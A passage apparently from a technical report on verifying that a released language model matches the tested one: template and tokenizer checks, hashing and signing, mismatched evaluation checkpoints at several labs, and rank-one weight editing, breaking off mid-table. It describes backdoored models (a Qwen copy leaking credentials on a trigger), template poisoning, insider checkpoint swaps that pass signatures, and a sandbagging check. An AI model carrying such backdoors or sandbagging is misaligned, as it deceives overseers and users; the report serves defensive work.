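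Some templates insert the current date, so the same conversation renders differently from day to day. The Rust library documented in docs.rs' *hf chat template* provides a clock fixed to one moment for such tests. Rendering needs no model or expensive hardware, so a reviewer can test thousands of conversations. But the test only covers the conversations in the set, so a template written to react to something else would pass. A reviewer should do an exact comparison first wherever one is possible.

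The equivalent check for tokenizers is to encode a fixed text with both versions and compare the results. llama.cpp has a similar check. Its *convert hf to gguf update* contains a passage of spaces, tabs, line breaks and emoji, with a comment that it must "exercise as much pre-tokenizer functionality as possible". During conversion, the software encodes this passage, computes a digest of the result and stops if the digest is not on a list of known tokenizers.

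That procedure identifies only the type of tokenizer. A text of 1,000 tokens can use at most 1% of a vocabulary with 100,000 entries, so the test would miss a change elsewhere. Comparing the two vocabularies entry by entry checks all of them and takes seconds. The reviewer still needs a long, varied sample of text, including code and several languages, to test the splitting rules.

The safest policy is to forbid code that runs when a model loads, by keeping the remote-code setting off and accepting only weight formats that cannot execute commands. Some new models make this difficult. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Moonshot replaced the usual text template for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, with a Python program that builds the token sequence directly. vLLM's developers wrote their own versions of the program in Python and Rust, but the command they recommend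 for serving the model still turns on remote code. If a release depends on such code, the laboratory should review it, include it in the approved files and fix the exact version. It should also render the test conversations with both the original program and every rewritten version.

Finally, the testers must use the template and settings that ship, even though this may lower the score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that applying the chat template lowered accuracy on 200 math questions for all six models tested, so the researchers left it out. That was reasonable for their experiment, but a release test done the same way would measure the model in a form that ordinary users never use. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found that fourteen models gave markedly more varied answers without their templates.

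The choice of chat template also affects safety results. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a mismatch between the training format and the deployed format led models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. They also found that templates with added safety instructions, combined with a safety-oriented system prompt, raised the refusal rate on jailbreak prompts by 12.5% on average, while the models still answered every harmless question. Refusal scores from such a setup would overstate the safety of a release that ships with a plain template.

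### Who performs these checks

Hugging Face scans more than other hosting platforms do, but these scans don't check whether a chat template is the right one. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that every file is scanned for malware at each commit, meaning each time someone saves a change to a repository. Hugging Face also scans for dangerous pickle files and leaked passwords, and its *Third-party scanner* describes an outside company's tool that detects malicious code in model files. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered templates as a test, Hugging Face's scan did not flag them, and the researchers then removed the files.

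The scanners are also little help with code that runs when a model loads. Siddiq and colleagues tried four scanners of the kind Hugging Face uses, and none flagged anything in that code, because they mainly examine stored model files. As of October 2025, the researchers found no documented automated scanning on ModelScope, OpenCSG or PyTorch Hub. The maintainers of OpenMMLab, a much smaller collection of 16 repositories, review each contribution by hand. No platform isolated this code while it ran.

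Fogel and colleagues reported the template problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. The company concluded that it was not a vulnerability in its system and planned no immediate change. LM Studio, which makes an application for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for what they download. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* for publishers includes testing their code examples in a clean environment but not checking the template or tokenizer.

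Companies that serve models do more, mainly to protect quality. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, says in *The Benchmark Gap* that it tests for differences between the template on Hugging Face and the one behind the developer's own service. This is the company's own account, and customers cannot repeat the test on its servers. Moonshot publishes a test suite for hosts of its models. The suite first checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings, then runs benchmarks. The full run takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. The suite would catch a broken template that harms performance, but probably not one that misbehaves only on rare inputs.

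Hugging Face could offer a limited version of the missing check with data it already has. Its checklist asks publishers of a compressed model to name the original model, so the platform could compare the two chat templates and display any difference, leaving readers to judge whether the change was legitimate. A malicious uploader could omit the original's name, but the omission would itself be a reason for caution.

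## Fingerprinting and signing the approved files

A reviewer needs a trustworthy reference to compare a release with the approved files. Keeping a second copy of a 140-gigabyte model is clumsy, and someone who can alter the release may be able to alter the copy too. A few lines of text can replace the copy, and signing that text exposes any later change to it.

### Digests and manifests

A hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, which most signing tools use, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same digest on every computer, and changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated digest.

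*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists two properties that make a digest useful for security: it is difficult to find two inputs with the same digest, and difficult to find an input that produces a given digest. There are about 10^77 possible SHA-256 digests, so someone who has changed one weight has no realistic chance of restoring the old digest by adjusting the others.

A manifest lists each release file and its digest. The table shows a toy release of three one-character files. The digests are real SHA-256 values, cut to their first eight characters. After approval, someone changed the temperature in the configuration file from 1 to 0, a one-byte change.

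| File | Approved content | Digest in the manifest | Content received | Digest recomputed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 | 4e074085 | 3 | 4e074085 | Match |
| Tokenizer | 2 | d4735e3a | 2 | d4735e3a | Match |
| Configuration | 1 | 6b86b273 | 0 | 5feceb66 | Mismatch |

Verification succeeds only if every file matches, so this release fails. It would also fail if only one byte of a 140-gigabyte weights file had changed. A fourth file that is not in the manifest would not cause a mismatch, so the checking software must also reject unlisted files.

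### Signatures and transparency logs

Whoever edited the configuration file could also edit the manifest and replace 6b86b273 with 5feceb66. A digital signature makes this edit detectable. The signer creates a linked pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer then uses the private key to compute a signature from the manifest's digest. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that manifest, but making a new signature requires the private key. Editing the manifest changes its digest, so the old signature no longer matches.

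The attacker could then sign the edited manifest with a different key. The check would succeed against the attacker's public key, so the person verifying has to decide beforehand whose key to accept and get it from a source the attacker doesn't control. NVIDIA's instructions for its model catalog are a little weak here, because they have the user download the certificate containing the public key from the same service that supplies the model. An organization that downloads models regularly should save the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and reuse it.

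Private keys can also leak. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties this identity to a new key. The signer then signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signing in a transparency log.

A transparency log is a public list. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove one without being detected. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one digest represents the whole list. Outsiders save this digest, so they can tell if someone later alters an old entry. Proving that one entry is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 digests, because each round of pairing halves the number left. The log doesn't stop anyone from signing a bad file, but a laboratory can check it for signatures that someone else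 made in its name.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing specification

Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer led work on a common format for signing models at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable tool in April. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the format in June.

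An OMS signature is a separate file distributed with the model, so signing does not modify the model or depend on its format. The file contains a manifest of all the model's files, optional annotations, and a single signature over the whole manifest. The signer can use a company's existing certificates, a self-signed certificate, a bare key pair or a Sigstore identity. With Sigstore, a laboratory can use the public service or run its own. A private service keeps unreleased models out of public view, but then only the laboratory's own staff can notice an unauthorized signature.

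*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, explains why one signature should cover all of a model's files. If each file has its own signature, the files can become inconsistent with one another, and users must fetch and check many signatures. A single signed manifest that lists a digest for each file avoids both problems and still lets users check only the files they need. CoSAI also describes a root digest, a single value that represents the whole model and can be included in other records.

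The format protects the chat template and configuration only if the publisher includes them in the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only some of the files, such as the weights, and then change templates and other small files freely. The attack in the paper used those unsigned files. Signing every file and verifying the signature when the model runs would block the attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do this.

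### Who signs and who checks

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. Users see a "Signed" badge and can verify the files themselves with the open-source tool. One example is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The badge confirms that NVIDIA published those files, but a customer would also need a signature from Meta to link them to Meta's original.

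Google prototyped a different arrangement on its model hub, Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a system in which the hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity, and Sigstore logs every signing. Uploaders don't have to do any extra work, but the hub becomes responsible for confirming who they are. CoSAI's claim that signing completely removes the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model is true when the producer signs before uploading. If the hub confirms the identities instead, someone who controls the hub could sign in another publisher's name, and the publisher would have to notice the entry in the log.

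Some organizations that could check signatures seem not to. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on clusters of servers. In its usual setup, KServe downloads the model each time a new copy starts, from an address whose contents can change, without verifying it. If someone has replaced the file at that address, the server loads the replacement and starts answering requests. Kliukovkin found that producers had begun to sign their models but that checking signatures at download was still manual. He has proposed building this check into KServe, and the project was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

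More companies have shown interest in model signing than have adopted it. OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) credits CoSAI's work to more than 40 industry partners, but NVIDIA is the only adopter described in the signing paper. Signing has a standard format, working tools and one large publisher that uses them consistently, but most systems that load models still don't require a signature.

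### Three levels of signing

CoSAI sorts signing practice into three maturity levels. The last column of the table applies them to a release.

| Level | What the producer signs | What a check could expose in a release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files, tied to the signer's identity | A file that changed after signing |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | The files and their links to the models they came from | A merged or compressed model with no signed link to the approved checkpoint |
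| 3. Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration | The files, the links, and statements about how the producer made and tested the model | A model that lacks a required statement, such as a passed safety test |

The process NVIDIA describes for NGC fits the first level. A laboratory that merges or quantizes its models after approval needs the second, because those steps change every digest, so the approved checkpoint's signature cannot be used to verify the files that ship. At the third level, software can enforce rules, for example by refusing to deploy a model unless an approved team has signed a statement containing the model's test results.

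Each of these statements is still only a claim by its signer. CoSAI recommends what it calls the claimant model, in which users believe a statement because they trust the identity behind it and withdraw that trust if the statement proves false. This gives a company a reason to be honest, but it does less to deter an employee who signs in the company's name, because a false statement damages the company's reputation.

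### What it costs to hash a large model

Gan and Ghodsi measured about 9 milliseconds to sign a manifest on a GPU. Hashing takes longer because the software has to read every byte. In their tests, hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 gigabytes, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, a 140-gigabyte model would take about 7 minutes and a one-terabyte model about 50.

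That delay is trivial for a release that happens every few weeks, but every fine-tune or quantization requires new digests and a new signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that verifying at every stage on ordinary processors is impractical for production work.

Kliukovkin's measurements suggest this is too pessimistic when servers download the model. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterward added up to 53%. A 140-gigabyte test model took 40.7 minutes to arrive from object storage, or about 57 megabytes per second. Even a slow hash function runs several times faster than that, so hashing mostly waits for the network.

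The delay from hashing is harder to avoid when the machine already has the model. Kliukovkin found that starting another copy in that case took 11.7 seconds, so a 7-minute check would make up nearly all of the wait. CoSAI suggests hashing files separately, and very large files in portions, so that many processor cores can work at once. Sixteen cores could in principle cut 7 minutes to under half a minute, if the storage could supply more than 5 gigabytes per second.

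Gan and Ghodsi's program, Sentry, hashes the weights on the GPU instead. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the hashes in pairs, as in a transparency log. The fastest version, which reads the weights directly from GPU memory, was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on an ordinary processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3, a hash function that is slow on ordinary processors. Many ordinary processors have special instructions for SHA-256, and the best speedup with that function in the main tests was about 30 times, or 52 times on a data-center GPU. For GPT2-XL, the fastest version needed only 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory.

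Checking the weights in GPU memory also catches changes that someone with access to the disk makes after software verifies a file but before it loads the file. Kliukovkin's own proposal is still partly exposed to such changes, because it checks the files once, when a copy starts, and another program with access to the same storage could alter them afterwards.

Sentry alone is not yet enough for a frontier model. The largest model that Gan and Ghodsi tested would fit on one consumer graphics card, while a model with trillions of weights is spread across many GPUs. Sentry supports only NVIDIA chips. Because it hashes blocks in a tree, its result differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the weight file, so a manifest would have to list both. It covers only the weights, so the template and configuration need a separate check. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the signer and verifier are honest and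 have secure machines.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature identifies who signed the files but does not show that anyone tested them. NVIDIA signs its models "just before publishing", after training, optimization and packaging. If someone swapped the checkpoint during packaging, NVIDIA would sign the replacement, and every customer who checked it would see the message "Verification succeeded."

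For this reason, CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Comparing the two manifests would then show whether anyone had swapped files that should not have changed in between.

Early signing has a side effect that CoSAI does not discuss. If the training system signs each of 20 near-equivalent checkpoints as it saves them, all 20 have valid signatures from the right key. Software that checks only whether the laboratory signed the model would accept any of them, or last year's model, so someone could ship a rejected candidate without forging anything.

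The laboratory can prevent this by approving a digest instead of a name or a folder. Whoever clears the release signs a short statement containing the root digest of the chosen checkpoint, and the release software rejects files that don't match it. Kliukovkin proposes the same check for servers. The operator writes the expected digest into the deployment settings, and the server won't start the model if the downloaded files differ. He combines this with signature checks because each covers a weakness of the other. The expected digest rules out old or substituted versions, and the signature ties the files to a known publisher.

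Fingerprints and signatures don't help if the attacker controls the approval. An insider who holds the signing key can sign any file, and one who can also edit the approved digest can make it match that file. Laboratories can make this harder by giving the two powers to different people and keeping the key in a device that requires two people to approve each use. A public log helps if the insider signs a second version after the honest one, because others can find the extra entry. If the insider swaps the files before the only signing, the log contains a single entry that looks normal.

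An outsider who steals a signing key can sign files just as its owner can. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack, in which customers installed a malicious software update that carried the company's valid signature. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports the same limit in a newer system, a signed manifest designed by the company OPAQUE that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving hardware proves it meets the developer's conditions. If an attacker extracts a key from the chip, signatures made with it are still valid and look the same as authorized ones.

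Compressed models are harder to trace to the developer's original, because outside volunteers make many of them. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) point out that a volunteer's signature on the compressed file would not connect it to the original, since a dishonest volunteer could sign a backdoored version just as validly. To make that connection, someone has to repeat the compression and compare digests. None of the 198 popular repositories of compressed models that they examined recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to do this from the published information alone.

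### Provenance before behavior

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) announced for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior". This means that before testing how a model behaves, a company should use the model's signature to confirm that the file it received is the one the developer published. The stated reason is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If a model has no signature, the guidance tells the company to record the model's integrity as an open risk.

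This order helps because behavioral tests can miss a backdoor if they don't include its trigger. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran through a coding tool and its input contained the trigger, it disclosed a project's credentials. The researchers thought almost none of a company's current defenses would detect this. Comparing the copy's digest with one from Alibaba would show in seconds that the copy had been altered, without anyone having to guess the trigger.

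The comparison works only if the developer is honest and its own process is sound. If the backdoor had been in the files that Alibaba published, the digests would have matched. In the same article, researchers at F5 Labs warn that many open-weight models come with undisclosed training data and no guarantee that the training pipeline was sound. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not inherently guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and says that producers must also test their models.

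Microsoft and NVIDIA do not treat a signature as a substitute for testing either. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that in December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of evaluations and training tools that uses the two companies' shared list of risks. NVIDIA also signs the models it packages for business customers and audits their code and weights.

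The guidance is for companies that download a model, which can treat the developer's signature as independent evidence. A laboratory that signs its own release has no such evidence, because the signature covers only what its own staff put into the signing process. For the laboratory, the equivalent rule would be to confirm, before relying on any test result, that the release files have the digests the testers recorded.

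### Digests of closed models

The developer of a closed model could publish the model's digest, but customers have no files to compare with it. It is unclear whether any developer does this. People from Anthropic, Cohere and Google, which all sell access to closed models, took part in CoSAI's work on signing, but the adoption described in the paper concerns files that customers can download.

Publishing a digest of the weights would commit a laboratory to them without revealing anything useful about them. The laboratory could not later present different weights to an auditor or a court as the model it had released. An independent tester could record the digest of the model it examined, and anyone could then check whether it matched the one the laboratory announced at launch.

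AI companies have some reasons to hesitate to publish digests of their models. Every update changes the digest, so a public list would reveal changes that companies now make without announcing them. A company that serves several compressed versions on different hardware would need a digest for each. Customers would still have to trust that the company's servers had loaded the listed model, unless the hardware could prove it.

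## Matching test results to the exact weights tested

A laboratory can publish a correct digest for its release and still report test scores from a different checkpoint. Several large developers have disclosed such mismatches and given ordinary reasons for them, but when mismatches are routine, a malicious one is harder to notice.

### Why test reports lag behind the model

Tests that involve people are slow, and training can continue while they run, so the laboratory often has a better checkpoint by the time the results arrive. Outside evaluators usually get an early version because they need access before launch for their findings to influence the release decision. Teams also make late fixes, for example when a nearly finished model keeps ignoring formatting instructions.

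Faster training makes the problem worse. According to the LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6.1 already existed when OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI could do most of GPT-6.1's training within a week. If that estimate is right, a new version can be ready before outsiders finish reading the report on the old one.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released its o1 model on December 5, 2024, with a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. The current version of the card lists two checkpoints (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI ran its refusal, jailbreak and multilingual tests on "o1-dec5-release". It used "o1-near-final-checkpoint" for external red teaming, in which outside experts try to provoke harmful behavior, and for its Preparedness evaluations, which measure dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. Further training between the two checkpoints improved how well the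 model followed instructions and formats. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because the changes were incremental improvements to the same base model.

OpenAI added this explanation on December 19, two weeks after the release. On December 17 it had launched an improved o1, which the card explicitly excludes. Three sets of weights had therefore been called o1 within a few weeks, and the card had results for two of them.

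Until OpenAI explained which versions of o1 it had tested, outsiders had to guess. On several of OpenAI's own benchmarks, o1 scored lower than the earlier o1-preview. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, quotes a suspicion that OpenAI had quantized the model too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon then said the company had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well. On December 11, thezvi asked OpenAI which results described the released model, and two days later he had no substantive answer. He concluded that even the refusal tests were for the older checkpoint. OpenAI's later explanation contradicts this, but he had no identifier to check the results against.

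OpenAI's judgment that the old results carried over is weakest for the capability tests, because a model that follows instructions better will often complete more tasks. METR, an outside tester that measures how well models work on their own, estimated that about 70% of o1's observed failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the provided tools correctly, as quoted by thezvi. A checkpoint with better instruction following might have avoided some of them. OpenAI rated o1 "medium" for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the highest level at which its rules allowed deployment. Nothing suggests that the released version would have rated higher, but the card can't rule it out because it has no capability results for that version.

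OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, published the next month, also names a near-final and a launched checkpoint, but OpenAI used the earlier one only for red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants. It ran all the other tests on the final model.

### Meta's Llama 4 Maverick

o1's tested and released versions were close relatives. Meta's case in April 2025 involved a variant that it had tuned for a different purpose. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, but according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, it was a variation optimized for conversation, and the downloadable model was a different one.

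LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, reproduces a statement in which LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this "was a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its policies.

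The downloadable version came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The post is a weak source for the exact rank. The released model did not do poorly on every benchmark, since Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked when it was released, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

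Meta disclosed part of this. Its launch announcement, also reproduced by Willison, credits the Arena score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", and the leaderboard entry had "Experimental" in its name. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions, but that Meta did not mention that the results came from a different model than the freely available one. A reader could take "experimental" to mean an early copy of the same weights. Because Maverick's weights are public, a digest of the tested weights next to the leaderboard entry would have let anyone who had downloaded the public weights check whether they were the same.

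### Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, every evaluation, unless otherwise noted, used the final snapshot (Anthropic's word for a checkpoint), which is the version the public can use.

The tests of dangerous capabilities are the main exception. Anthropic ran these on several snapshots with safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on chemical and biological tests and others on hacking or autonomy, so Anthropic counted the highest score any of them achieved.

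This is a cautious choice for dangerous capabilities, because measurement noise can only push the highest score up. For refusals or honesty, the cautious equivalent would be the worst score of any snapshot. Neither method covers untested snapshots. Anthropic found that strengths vary between snapshots, which is also a reason to doubt that results carry over from one to another. However, its snapshots came from various points in training and probably differ more than two late checkpoints would.

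When a test combines outputs from several snapshots of a model, the result may not describe any one of them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of a check for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from a mixture of two partially trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and another variant. The sample can show whether sandbagging was common during development, but only some of the transcripts are evidence about the released weights.

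The outside evaluators had little time. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot over three working days and found no sabotage of safety research. It later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received early checkpoints on January 24 and 26. Anthropic first corrected the published card on February 6, so Apollo's first access came at most 13 days before release. The model often remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo decided it could not give a formal assessment without substantial further experiments.

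The card also shows why the record of a test result needs the settings and the version of the test software as well as a digest of the weights. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the same model scored 65.4% at its highest effort setting and 55.1% at its lowest. After release, Anthropic lowered one web-research score from 83.97% to 83.73] because better software had detected more cheating, although the weights had not changed.

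### How developers identified models in late 2026

More recent documents identify models mainly by name and date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, used in ChatGPT, from the July version, which the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work still ran. Anthropic's October model report (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 with a release date of September 2026.

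A month identifies a model version only if the model was updated no more than once that month. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a separate addendum for an October 29 update to Luna. If these cover different weights, "the October version of Luna" could refer to either set.

The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that OpenAI corrected its health-benchmark scores on September 22 after finding a misconfigured test. But the log and the sections on training and internal deployment contain no checkpoint name or digest, whereas the corrected o1 card named its checkpoints. OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at their launch, so the Astra card's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol may come from different weights than the scores in Sol's own card.

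Developers can also publish reports after releasing the model. On October 27, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 24 days after it updated ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI may keep exact digests internally. It encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them, which makes a swap harder, but outsiders can't use these protections to match a score to a model.

### How an accepted gap hides a malicious one

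Nothing public suggests that any of these cases involved a covert substitution, but they lead reviewers to expect a mismatch between the tested and released models. Someone who swaps in a variant after testing could call it an incremental post-training improvement, and reviewers who have accepted that description before would have little reason to question it.

Suppose someone tampers with 1 release in 1,000 and that tampering always leaves an unexplained mismatch between the tested digest and the shipped one. If 60% of honest releases also have such a mismatch, finding one raises the probability of tampering only from 0.1% to 0.17%, which is too low to justify an investigation. If only 1% of honest releases have one, the probability rises to about 9%, which is high enough to justify one. Comparing digests is therefore useful for detecting tampering only when honest teams explain their changes.

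### A rule for tests and later changes

Every test result should include the digest of the exact files tested, the test settings and the test software version. A reviewer should treat a result without a digest as evidence about an unknown model. An outside evaluator of a closed model has to get the digest from the laboratory and trust it, unless hardware can prove which weights ran.

The laboratory then lists every change between the tested files and the shipped ones, giving the digests before and after, who made the change, why, and how large it was. OpenAI's explanation for o1 would partly meet this standard, since it gives a reason (better instruction following) and a rough size (incremental, same base model). It doesn't include digests or a measurement of the change, or say who made it.

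Measures of the size of a change to the weights should include the amount of extra training, the share of weights that changed and how many answers differ on a fixed set of prompts. Size should never be the only criterion, because Microsoft's sleeper agent needed edits to fewer than ten neurons.

The laboratory also decides in advance which changes trigger which tests. The table shows one way to do this. The short set is a fixed selection of the most important automated tests, such as tests of whether the model refuses the most dangerous requests and tests of the capabilities closest to a danger threshold.

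| Change since the tests | What happens before release |
|---|---|
| None, and the digests match | Run the short set, to catch errors in loading or setup |
| Chat template, tokenizer or default settings | Run the short set and compare the rendered conversations |
| Compression or conversion by a recorded procedure | Run every automated safety test on the converted files |
| Further training, fully recorded | Run every automated test, and repeat human tests for any capability that scored near a danger threshold |
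| Any change without a recorded author and reason | Stop the release until someone explains it, then run the full set |

Laboratories already have suitable material for the short set. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing against new models. Anthropic ran about 2,400 simulated investigations in its automated audit of Opus 4.6 and ran the same ones on other Claude models for comparison.

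A short set of test prompts must still be large enough to detect a meaningful change. For example, o1 gave safe answers to 92% of OpenAI's challenging harmful requests, and detecting a fall to 88% would take about 880 prompts on each version, assuming an 80% chance of detection and a 5% significance threshold. Even a much larger set would probably miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger, so the list of changes and their digests has to cover that risk.

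### Strict or lenient thresholds

Laboratories could avoid most of the problem by freezing a checkpoint, testing it and releasing it unchanged. Later improvements would go into the next release. OpenAI launched its improved o1 only 12 days after the first one, so the late changes to the December 5 version could perhaps have waited. However, the released model would be slightly worse than the best one available, which companies in close competition are reluctant to accept.

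Some evidence suggests that not everything needs retesting. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found that models sharing a pretraining run had almost the same jailbreak weaknesses, though not the same overall failure rates. But those models differed only by a random seed, whereas o1's late training was meant to change its behavior.

Thresholds that flag small differences also produce false alarms. If a laboratory repeats 20 independent tests and treats any difference significant at the 5% level as a failure, an unchanged model will fail at least one test 64% of the time, and staff would soon learn to dismiss failures. Lowering the threshold to 0.25% per test cuts the overall rate to about 5%, but detecting the same fall in safe answers then takes about 1,670 prompts on each version, nearly twice as many as at the 5% threshold.

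Time pressure can make tests less reliable. Anthropic says its staff, short of time, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it. The company didn't think this was a significant risk for that model, but warned that teams may come to accept code changes they don't fully understand. A rule that forces a complete retest two days before launch would make that more likely. It could also discourage safety fixes if every small repair meant repeating weeks of work.

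The sensible compromise is to record every change but be more flexible about retesting. Recording a change takes minutes, so no deadline justifies skipping it. The amount of retesting can depend on how far below a danger threshold the near-final checkpoint scored. If it scored far below, a small documented fix is unlikely to push the final model over the threshold, but a score just below calls for a repeat test.

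An urgent fix can ship after the short set of tests, with a fixed deadline for the remaining tests and an automatic rollback if the team misses it. Rolling back is simpler because the older version already has test results under its own digest.

Early access and a final check together serve outside evaluators better than either does alone. Evaluators can develop their tests on an early snapshot, then repeat the most important ones during a day or two with the release candidate. The UK institute's confirmation for Opus 4.6 came close to this. An evaluator who finds something worrying in the early snapshot will also know its digest, and can tell whether the laboratory fixed the problem or merely supplied a different model.

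## Direct weight edits and how small a change can matter

A log of changes between testing and release won't include secret edits to the weights, because it relies on people reporting what they did. Training logs may not show these edits either, because a weight edit needs no training run, only a program that calculates new values and saves the file. The best-known method came from research into how models store facts, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

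### Correcting a single fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a language model stores a fact such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each statement. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers representing the words "Space Needle", and the model often stopped predicting "Seattle". In the third, they added the same noise but restored one of the model's internal states to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that state had helped to carry the fact.

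Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which processes each token separately. Attention, which moves information between tokens, contributed little at that position.

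The feed-forward part contains two weight matrices. The first produces a list of numbers that Meng and colleagues treat as a key, and the second, W, turns the key into another list, the value. For the Space Needle, the value would include what the model recalls about the tower. Every value comes from the same weights in W, so changing the value for one key can disturb the others. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same idea to Mamba, a language model with a different design, because any matrix can store values by key in this way.

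Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W so that one key returns a new value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the matrix before the edit, and W′ is the matrix after it.
- k is the key for the subject, written as a column of numbers. The researchers average it over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name.
- v is the new value. A search finds one that makes the model give the new answer but otherwise describe the subject much as before.
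- C records which keys are common. It equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- The raised T turns a column into a row.
- Λ is a column proportional to v − Wk, the gap between the new value and the one W returns now.

The denominator of Λ is a single number that scales the edit so that W′k is exactly v. Many other matrices would return v for k, but W′ disturbs the values of the other keys least, because C⁻¹ reduces the change for keys that are common in ordinary text.

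The edit adds one column, Λ, multiplied by one row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, which is why mathematicians call it rank-one.

### A worked example with nine weights

In 2019 Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega. A model trained on older text would still name Bujumbura. Suppose W is a 3×3 matrix, the key for Burundi is (1, 2, 2), and all keys are equally common, so C has no effect. For this key, W currently returns (4, 7, 4), which stands for Bujumbura. The value for Gitega is (4.9, 6.1, 5.8).

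The gap between the two values is (0.9, −0.9, 1.8). The dot product of the key with itself is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so Λ is the gap divided by 9, or (0.1, −0.1, 0.2). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 2, 2) gives the change to each weight.

| Row of W | Weights before | Change | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|
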